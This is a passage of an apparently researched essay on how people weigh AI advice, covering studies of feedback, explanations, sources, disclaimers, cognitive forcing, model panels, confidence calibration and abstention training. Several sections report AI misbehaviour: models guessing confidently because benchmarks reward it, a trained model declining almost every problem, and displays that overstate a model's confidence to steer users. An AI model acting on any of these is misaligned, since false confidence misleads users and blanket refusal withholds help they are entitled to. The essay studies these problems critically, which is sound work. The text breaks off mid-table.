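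Among studies that showed people the AI's explanations, the Bayes factor is 21, which would move someone from 50% confidence in an effect to about 95%. Among studies without explanations, it is 0.59, which is slight evidence against an effect. Berger and colleagues suggest that people can learn from explanations only when feedback lets them check whether the AI is reliable. This makes sense, because a user who sees both the explanations and the outcomes might notice that the AI is usually wrong when it relies on a certain feature.

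I would trust that 95% less than the calculation alone would justify. The estimate for combining explanations and feedback rests on 24 effect sizes from at most ten studies. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, so the studies with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the other factors Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, but that can't rule out differences nobody recorded. Feedback can also make people better at the task without teaching them anything about the machine.

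Averages over a whole session may hide learning, because they mix early trials with later ones. Berger and colleagues followed people trial by trial in three studies and found that they gradually agreed more with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Experiments that assign feedback at random, such as the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, are more convincing on the narrower question of whether feedback changes reliance. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle study, feedback and payment together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice.

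### How often do people get feedback in real life?

In these experiments, participants saw the right answer moments after deciding. Jones and colleagues think such quick feedback is probably unusual elsewhere. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months to arrive, and a failed job application has many possible causes. Some questions, such as who was to blame for a quarrel, never get a definite answer.

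Even regular results can mislead. Suppose the shop manager's program forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas on the day of the festival, but customers would have bought 160. She orders 100 and sells out. Her records show sales of 100, so the forecast looks perfect even though it was far too low.

Learning also takes more results than people might expect. Suppose a user trusts a machine only if it gets at least eight of its first ten answers right. By chance, she would reject a machine that is right 80% of the time in 32% of cases, and accept one that is right 60% of the time in 17% of cases. With 50 answers and a pass mark of 36, each mistake would happen only about 5% or 6% of the time. Even then, she would learn only the machine's average accuracy. To find out whether it is worse on hard questions, she would need a similar number of results for hard questions alone.

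Telling people how accurate a machine is would spare them from having to learn it through experience. In a judge-adviser experiment, *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* compared advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two. Stating the accuracy increased people's use of all three, and they used the more accurate sources more. But a stated figure helps only if it holds for the user's own questions, and a chatbot that answers questions on every subject has no single accuracy figure.

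### Checking in real conversations

Users who don't get feedback can look for it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often they do. It analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each together with the user's next message. The conversations date from before November 2025 and come from two collections, one that people had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to release for research.

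In about three quarters of these exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. The user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases, and carried on without questioning it in the rest.

People may have checked some of the other 71% of answers too. Someone who looks up an answer elsewhere and finds that it is right will usually carry on without mentioning it, so the check won't appear in the transcript. Biswas and Lin also don't know which answers were wrong, so nobody can say whether 28.7% is too little scrutiny or too much. A language model sorted the messages. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with about nine in ten of the messages it had classed as checks or challenges, but nobody measured how many it missed.

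Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is also a weak check, because the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. This is similar to Emma's problem with machine C.

Scrutiny varied greatly between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). One reason may be that users can often see at once that something is wrong with technical advice, for example when a program doesn't run.

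If people become warier after catching an error, they should be more likely to dispute the next answer. Users disputed 34.6% of answers immediately after disputing one, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. But about three quarters of that 25-point gap arises because some conversations contain more disputes throughout. The order of the exchanges accounts for only about 6 points, and some of those repeated disputes were probably about the same unresolved mistake.

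## Do explanations, sources and warnings help people reject wrong advice?

Users who get no feedback and seldom ask for evidence need another way to spot a wrong answer. Designers have tried adding explanations, source links and warnings to the advice, or withholding it until the user has thought about the question.

An explanation, source or warning works if it lowers over-reliance more than it raises under-reliance. If the machine is usually right, even equal changes in the two do harm. Suppose a user disagrees with a machine on 100 two-option questions, and the machine is right on 75 of them. A warning makes her 10 percentage points less likely to switch to the machine's answer, whether it is right or wrong. On average, she avoids 2.5 mistakes on the 25 questions the machine gets wrong and makes 7.5 new ones on the 75 it gets right. At this accuracy, the warning has to cut over-reliance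 by more than three percentage points for every point it adds to under-reliance.

### Explanations of shapes and explanations of arguments

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles and verbal logic. In the visual puzzles, people choose which of eight panels completes a pattern of shapes.

In the first study, 27 students each worked on up to 16 puzzles. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the image most affected another model's answer.

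| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence, but the study found no gain in accuracy from it. With only 27 people, the study could have missed a small gain.

In a second study, 100 students in five groups of 20 attempted ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of them. Students without AI got 24.6% right and the groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, but no kind of extra information clearly improved scores compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Students who read Claude's explanations corrected only 16% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5%, though the differences between groups could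 be due to chance.

The results for verbal logic were very different. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six right. The table shows how often students gave ChatGPT-5's answer when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when it was wrong.

| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Right answers overall |
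|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When students saw the model's explanations, they followed more of its right advice and corrected more of its wrong advice. They scored higher than the model's 60%, which people rarely do when working with a machine more accurate than they are. But they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

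With only twenty people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, although a 24-point gap in overall accuracy is unlikely to be chance. The evidence on correcting errors is weaker, because Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake.

### When checking is easier than solving

Explanations help with arguments but not with shapes, probably because an explanation helps people catch errors only if checking it takes less effort than solving the problem. If checking is just as hard, people may as well solve the problem themselves or accept the machine's answer.

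Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

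On the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance. It made no clear difference on mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, which people could solve more easily themselves. In a second study, people got the route in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it on the maze. They followed wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as often as people who got no explanation.

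When a paragraph explains a pattern of shapes, the reader has to translate each sentence back into the picture. An explanation of an LSAT question is easier to compare with the question because both are in words. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that the explanation should match the format of the task. But their visual and verbal studies also used different models and explanations of different quality, so they can't say which difference mattered.

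The maze studies also made errors unusually easy to see, because anyone who followed the highlighted route would run into a wall. When a chatbot supports a wrong answer with an invented fact, the reader has no such obvious sign of the error.

Making advice easy to check isn't enough either. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments could have checked the bat-and-ball answer in seconds, but they mostly didn't. People in the maze studies had already seen the AI make mistakes in practice rounds, which may have given them a reason to check. This would fit the tentative finding that explanations help more when people also get feedback.

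### Links that few people open

Looking at a source is often the easiest way to check a factual answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of sources from the effect of explanations. Each of 308 people answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing a response from a fictional chatbot, Theta. Theta was right half of the time. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

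The first two columns of figures show how often people gave Theta's answer. The last two are rough calculations of people's overall accuracy. The third column is for Theta as it was, and the fourth is for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, assuming people respond to it in the same way.

| Response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Accuracy with Theta | Accuracy with a 90% chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
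| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Because the questions had surprising answers, people agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

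Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy with Theta, but with a chatbot that is right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation to the sources would raise accuracy, because the extra right answers people accepted would outnumber the extra errors.

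Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one link for only about a quarter of the responses that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Part of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. People who opened a link still gave Theta's wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time.

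The links in this experiment were real and mostly led to accurate pages. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented sources could mislead people further. Explanations may also discourage checking. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people used the underlying evidence to check an AI's verdicts in all conditions, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed thin or flawed.

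Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83% of the consistent wrong ones. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. Still, 70% is high, given that readers could have disproved these answers from the explanations alone.

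### Disclaimers, highlighted doubts and implied answers

A disclaimer is easy to add, which may be why it is so common. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate aids. Their 400 participants each answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often.

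One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw a reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might lack context. A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw advice that implied the answer without stating it, for example by giving every step of a calculation except the last.

On the LSAT questions, the over-reliance and under-reliance rates were:

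| Advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| With implied answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting cut over-reliance by 18 points but raised under-reliance by 14, so it mostly made people follow the advice less. Implied answers did somewhat better, cutting over-reliance by 19 points and raising under-reliance by 8. Only the disclaimer lowered both rates. It was also the only aid that clearly improved Bo and colleagues' combined measure, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice (p = 0.04), but this is weak support because they compared an aid with unchanged advice 36 times. No aid clearly raised final accuracy on either task.

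The disclaimer's benefit also didn't carry over to the jars. Implied answers had the strongest effect there, but they made people less likely to follow helpful advice as well as harmful advice, by almost as much. People moved towards harmful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, and towards helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%. Some probably skipped the calculation the advice left out and kept their own number.

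None of this made people good judges of their own decisions. Across all the groups, people's confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they decided well.

Other studies suggest that a standing disclaimer may not help much. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people respond to chatbot errors and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, warnings and information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but no less influenced by the false claims they read.

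A warning or hedge attached to every answer doesn't help people choose which answers to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues found more promising results for specific information. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three fields, much as telling forecasters which facts an algorithm used helped them adjust its predictions. The reviewers also note that few studies measure whether people became suspicious or checked anything. Most record only the final decision, so when a warning fails, it often isn't clear whether people ignored it or checked and missed the error.

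### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, and gives the example of having doctors consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known early test of the idea with AI advice. The 199 people in its analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

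| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled how often people found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals. By a rough calculation, people with forcing were about 5 points less accurate on the meals where the AI was right. These meals outnumbered the others three to one, so the losses cancelled most of the gains.

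People also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that wants people to enjoy its product has a reason to avoid forcing designs. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

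Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing may have made people more likely to defer to the machine in some studies.

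Bo and colleagues point out that the judge-adviser experiment is itself a kind of forcing, because everyone answers before seeing the advice. Much of the evidence that people discount advice therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer. Someone who goes straight to a chatbot has no first answer to defend and may well rely on its advice more.

### Asking several models

People can also compare answers from several machines. If the machines make different mistakes, users can tell from a disagreement that at least one is wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* tested this with panels of one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date.

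People were more accurate with advice from three models than from one when predicting income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating outcomes (68% against 64%), but not clearly so when predicting reoffending. Advice from five models was not clearly better than advice from one on any of the tasks.

The odds rule gives the weight a panel's vote should have. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3, and each vote against it divides them by 7/3. Only the margin matters, so a three-to-two vote should count the same as one model's advice. The table compares the weight the vote should have with how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

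| Vote | Chance that the majority is right, if mistakes are unrelated | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three to two | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Four to one | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five to none | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People gave a three-to-two vote among five models less weight than the advice of a single model. Some participants said the disagreement confused them, and the advice didn't improve their accuracy when the vote was this close. Their caution may have been reasonable, though. The models had all been trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably split mainly on people who were hard to predict, about whom even the majority was often wrong.

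Agreement among the models had the opposite effect. When three models agreed on someone's income, people who disagreed with them switched to a right answer 90% of the time, compared with 46% when one model dissented. But they also gave up a right answer 79% of the time, compared with 40% when one model dissented. People trusted the panel more but were no better at spotting its errors.

The paper attributes this partly to pressure to conform, like the pressure people feel in a human group. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority. But others said they were simply counting votes, and following a unanimous panel can also be a sensible response to strong evidence. Only one of the six groups that saw ordinary panels showed a clear link between feeling more pressure and switching more. Giving the models faces, names and a conversational tone did not clearly change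 how much people relied on them.

Agreement means less when models tend to make the same mistakes, as current chatbots do. If all five models always made the same ones, a unanimous answer would be 70% likely to be right, not 99%. Users can't tell from the votes how alike the models are, and a company could easily produce a unanimous panel by running five slightly different copies of one model.

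## What would a model have to do for people to weigh its advice well?

Warnings, highlights and panels of models can only pass on information that the models provide. If a model seems as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones, no display can help users choose which to reject. To fix this, a model would have to do four things:

- estimate its chance of being right separately for each answer
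- express that estimate in terms that readers interpret correctly
- decline to answer when its answer is worth less than the user's own
- say which facts it lacks

### Why average calibration isn't enough

Suppose two models answer the same 100 open-ended questions and get 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% on every question. Model B's is 90% on 60 of the questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. A user working alone can answer 60% of the questions in each of these two groups correctly.

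| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| User's best score with the model | 70 | 78 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but Model A doesn't help her choose when to follow it, so the best she can do is copy every answer. With Model B, she can follow the answers given with 90% confidence and use her own for the rest, which gives her 54 + 24 = 78 correct answers.

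Models sometimes hedge without being prompted, but their hedging is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges were somewhat informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong compared with 40% of unhedged ones, but discrimination between right and wrong answers was only 0.56.

The models rarely mentioned missing facts either. Some questions left out information needed to answer them, such as who or what they were about. When the models answered these questions instead of asking for clarification, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 answers named the gap or stated an assumption. Naming the gap would be an easy way to help, because the user often knows the missing fact. A parent who reads "assuming an adult patient" above a drug dose can see that the dose doesn't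 apply to her child. Forecasters in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment made smaller errors once they knew which facts the algorithm used.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. A model first learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

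A model can say "I don't know", but most tests give that no more credit than a wrong answer. Even guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, then has a better expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. If it declines when it doesn't know, it gets 60 right and none wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the guesser higher. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that admitting ignorance might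 score less than a fair answer with made-up facts.

Human feedback can train a model to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

Exam boards have long dealt with guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

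score from answering = p − (1 − p)k

This is above 0, the score for declining, when

p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t / (1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

The best confidence threshold for declining a question depends on who is asking. Suppose Model B declines the 40 questions on which it is only 40% sure, and its users follow every answer it gives and use their own answers when it declines.

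| User's accuracy alone | Score if Model B always answers | Score if it declines those 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 62 |
| 40% | 70 | 70 |
| 60% | 70 | 78 |
| 95% | 70 | 92 |

No single penalty suits both the first user and the last. Declining to answer hurts the first user, who would have done better with a 40% answer than with her own. It helps the last user a lot, though he would score 95 if he ignored the model.

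Kalai and colleagues propose putting the threshold in the question, for example "answer only if you are more than 75% sure". The same model could then decline more often for an expert than for a beginner. Some earlier methods trained a separate model for each penalty, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt sets. The paper reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and people often misjudge their own accuracy.

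### When a penalty teaches the wrong lesson

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Adding a penalty to the reward to teach the model to decline when it is unsure can instead teach it to treat every question the same way.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested fixed penalties for wrong answers on school maths problems. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so it would gain on average by answering everything as long as the penalty was below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3.

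| Penalty | Answering pays above | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1–3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more |

The model had declined 2% of problems before training, so the three lower penalties changed very little. At a penalty of 2.9, its accuracy soon rose past 75%, which made answering nearly everything worthwhile. At 9.4, its accuracy on the problems it answered never got above about 80%, short of the 90% needed to make answering worthwhile, and it stopped answering. Much like the forecaster who gives every piece of advice the same weight, it even declined the problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training, where answering would almost certainly have been worthwhile.

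The choice of training questions may help. The developers of Beam, a language model, gave it 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering scores higher on average when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. Their training method compares several responses to the same question, so the model can't learn anything about declining from a question it always answers. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they therefore chose some questions that the model sometimes declined and sometimes got wrong, and others that it sometimes declined and sometimes got right. They report that Beam learned to decline selectively, though these questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning.

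Another option, which needs no extra training, is to withhold any answer when the model's confidence in it falls below a cut-off. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares training with this filter. It also checks whether trained models respond to thresholds that weren't used in training, and whether the gains carry over to a new set of questions. These seem like the right tests, since training isn't worth doing if it can't beat a filter.

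### Training a model to state its confidence

A model that declines to answer gives the user nothing, even if it had a decent guess. If it gave the guess with an honest confidence figure, each user could decide whether that figure was high enough to rely on the guess.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to do this by adding a penalty for misstated confidence. If "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

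reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecaster's probabilities are. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A model earns the most by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, an honest model earns p² on average. Model A would therefore earn 0.49 per question and Model B 0.55, even though they get the same number right, so the reward favours discrimination as well as calibration.

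Some rules that favour honest confidence would not work here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the logarithm of the probability, another standard score, is a problem because its penalty has no upper limit. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it reported its confidence honestly, but it could earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the squared penalty, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but the honest attempt averages 0.25.

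This reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. A stated confidence of 70% amounts to answering at every threshold below 70% and declining at every threshold above it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a suitably scaled answer-or-decline reward over all thresholds from 0 to 100% and gets the same formula. Training a model to state its confidence honestly therefore prepares it for users with any threshold.

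*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made models' calibration worse, while a reward that uses the Brier score improved it. Other researchers have also built on the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies it to the probabilities a model gives to each possible confidence figure, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

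A good scoring rule rewards a model for stating its confidence honestly, but it can't give the model information it doesn't have. If a model has no information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, its best strategy is to state its average accuracy every time, like Model A. The scoring rule also doesn't measure what a reader concludes. A model could learn to state its confidence correctly and still follow the figure with an explanation that leaves the reader much surer.

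### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals), so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have declined.

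Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model answers wrongly among the questions it doesn't get fully right. In October 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, followed by 14% for Command A+. A model can know far more than most and still have a much higher rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get fully right.

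A low rate doesn't make a model useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was outside the top three, which means that it got at most about 48% of the questions right. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of how two of the three top scorers dealt with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
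| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which is better depends on how well users can find answers without the model. Suppose someone follows every answer the model gives and, when it gives none, finds the right answer alone on a share u of those questions. They would score about 59 + 37u with Gemini and 68 + 10u with Claude, so Gemini is better if u is above roughly 35%. A lawyer with a good library should probably prefer Gemini, especially if a wrong answer would be worse for her than no answer. Someone with nowhere else to look might get more right answers from Claude.

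### Should a model overstate its confidence?

If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating the confidence shown with it might compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this before chatbots were common. Participants answered two-option questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic and how much a person earned. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same scale and could then adjust their response. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was fairly well calibrated.

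The researchers used data from 246 people to model how users respond to advice. People adjusted their response only about half the time. The researchers then used a computer to search for the change in displayed confidence that would make the simulated users most accurate. The resulting change never reversed a recommendation, but it made the advice look more certain and never displayed confidence near 50%.

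In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, half saw the original confidence and half saw the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

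Exaggeration worked because the advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions and people were right on only 64% to 73%, so almost anything that made them follow the advice more would have helped. That is also a reason to be wary of exaggeration, which didn't make it any easier to tell from the advice which answers were wrong.

Overstating a machine's confidence would backfire with people who already rely on it enough. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of being right but displays 80%. Farah has a 50% chance of being right on her own and switches only if the machine's figure is at least 20 points above her own confidence. George has a 70% chance and takes the figure at face value. If their confidence matches their accuracy, both switch, which raises Farah's chance of being right to 60% but lowers George's to 60%.

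| Displayed confidence | Farah's chance of being right | George's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 50% | 70% |
| 80% (exaggerated) | 60% | 60% |

Farah gains 10 points, while George loses 10 because he trusted the figure, even though he behaved properly. Many chatbot users also trust the advice they get without being encouraged to, as Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments showed.

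Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say that it isn't suitable for practical use. They also didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time. Users who get feedback might learn to read "80%" as 60%, which would cancel the benefit and leave them distrustful of figures from other machines that aren't exaggerated. The training described above also penalizes exaggeration. Under the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.28 if it says 80%.

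The same temptation exists with estimates. Suppose the shop manager forecasts sales of 120 umbrellas and the program's best forecast is 100. If she moves 0.4 of the way toward it, she ends up at 112. The program could get her to 100 by displaying 70, but a colleague who copied that number would order 30 umbrellas too few.

### Advice for people who follow only some of it

A developer can allow for partial compliance without misstating anything. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) examines whether a machine should recommend something different to a person who follows its recommendations some of the time and otherwise does what they have always done.

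When decisions are separate, a model shouldn't change its advice because people follow only some of it. If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients and follows the advice on only half of them, the advice is less valuable, but the best recommendation for each patient is still the best treatment.

For linked decisions, the best recommendation can change, because the first step may be good only if the person also takes the second. One of their examples fits a new treatment that works slightly better than the usual one if a doctor handles it correctly, but does serious harm if she starts it and then falls back on old habits. With one choice of numbers, the usual treatment is worth 0.50 and the new one, followed perfectly, 0.55. If the doctor follows each recommendation with probability c, the advice to use the new treatment is worth

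0.50 + c² − 0.95c

At c = 0.5 this is 0.275, about half the value of having no advice. The new treatment beats the old one only if she follows the advice more than 95% of the time. Below that rate, the machine should recommend the treatment she already knows how to use.

The losses were smaller in their simulations of more realistic problems. In one, a machine slowly wears out and the operator's habit is never to repair it. Advice that assumed full compliance was still the best as long as the operator followed it at least 88% of the time. At lower rates, it achieved up to 13% less than the best advice. They didn't test the idea on people, and to use it, a developer would first have to find out how often users follow advice and what they do when they don't.

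Warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba often overruled an algorithm that chose box sizes, partly because it lacked information about which items would fold or squash. Sun and colleagues (2022) changed the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to overrule it. Workers then overruled it 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

Unlike exaggerated confidence, this kind of adjustment gives doctors good advice whether or not they comply, and it includes the reason. An example is "Use the standard treatment unless you can commit to weekly checks."

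### A test for developers

Developers can begin testing a model without users. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, then asking the same questions at different thresholds and comparing how often it is right and wrong at each. At a threshold of 90%, at least nine in ten of its answers should be right, and it should decline more often than at 50%. A model that answers the same questions at every threshold isn't following the instruction.

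But a model can pass this check and still mislead people, so the second stage has to involve users. A developer could randomly assign people to work alone or with the model, score the model alone on the same questions, and report the results separately for each task and level of expertise. The table shows possible results for an invented model, with each person answering 100 two-option questions.

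| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 right | 90 right |
| Model alone | 80 right | 80 right |
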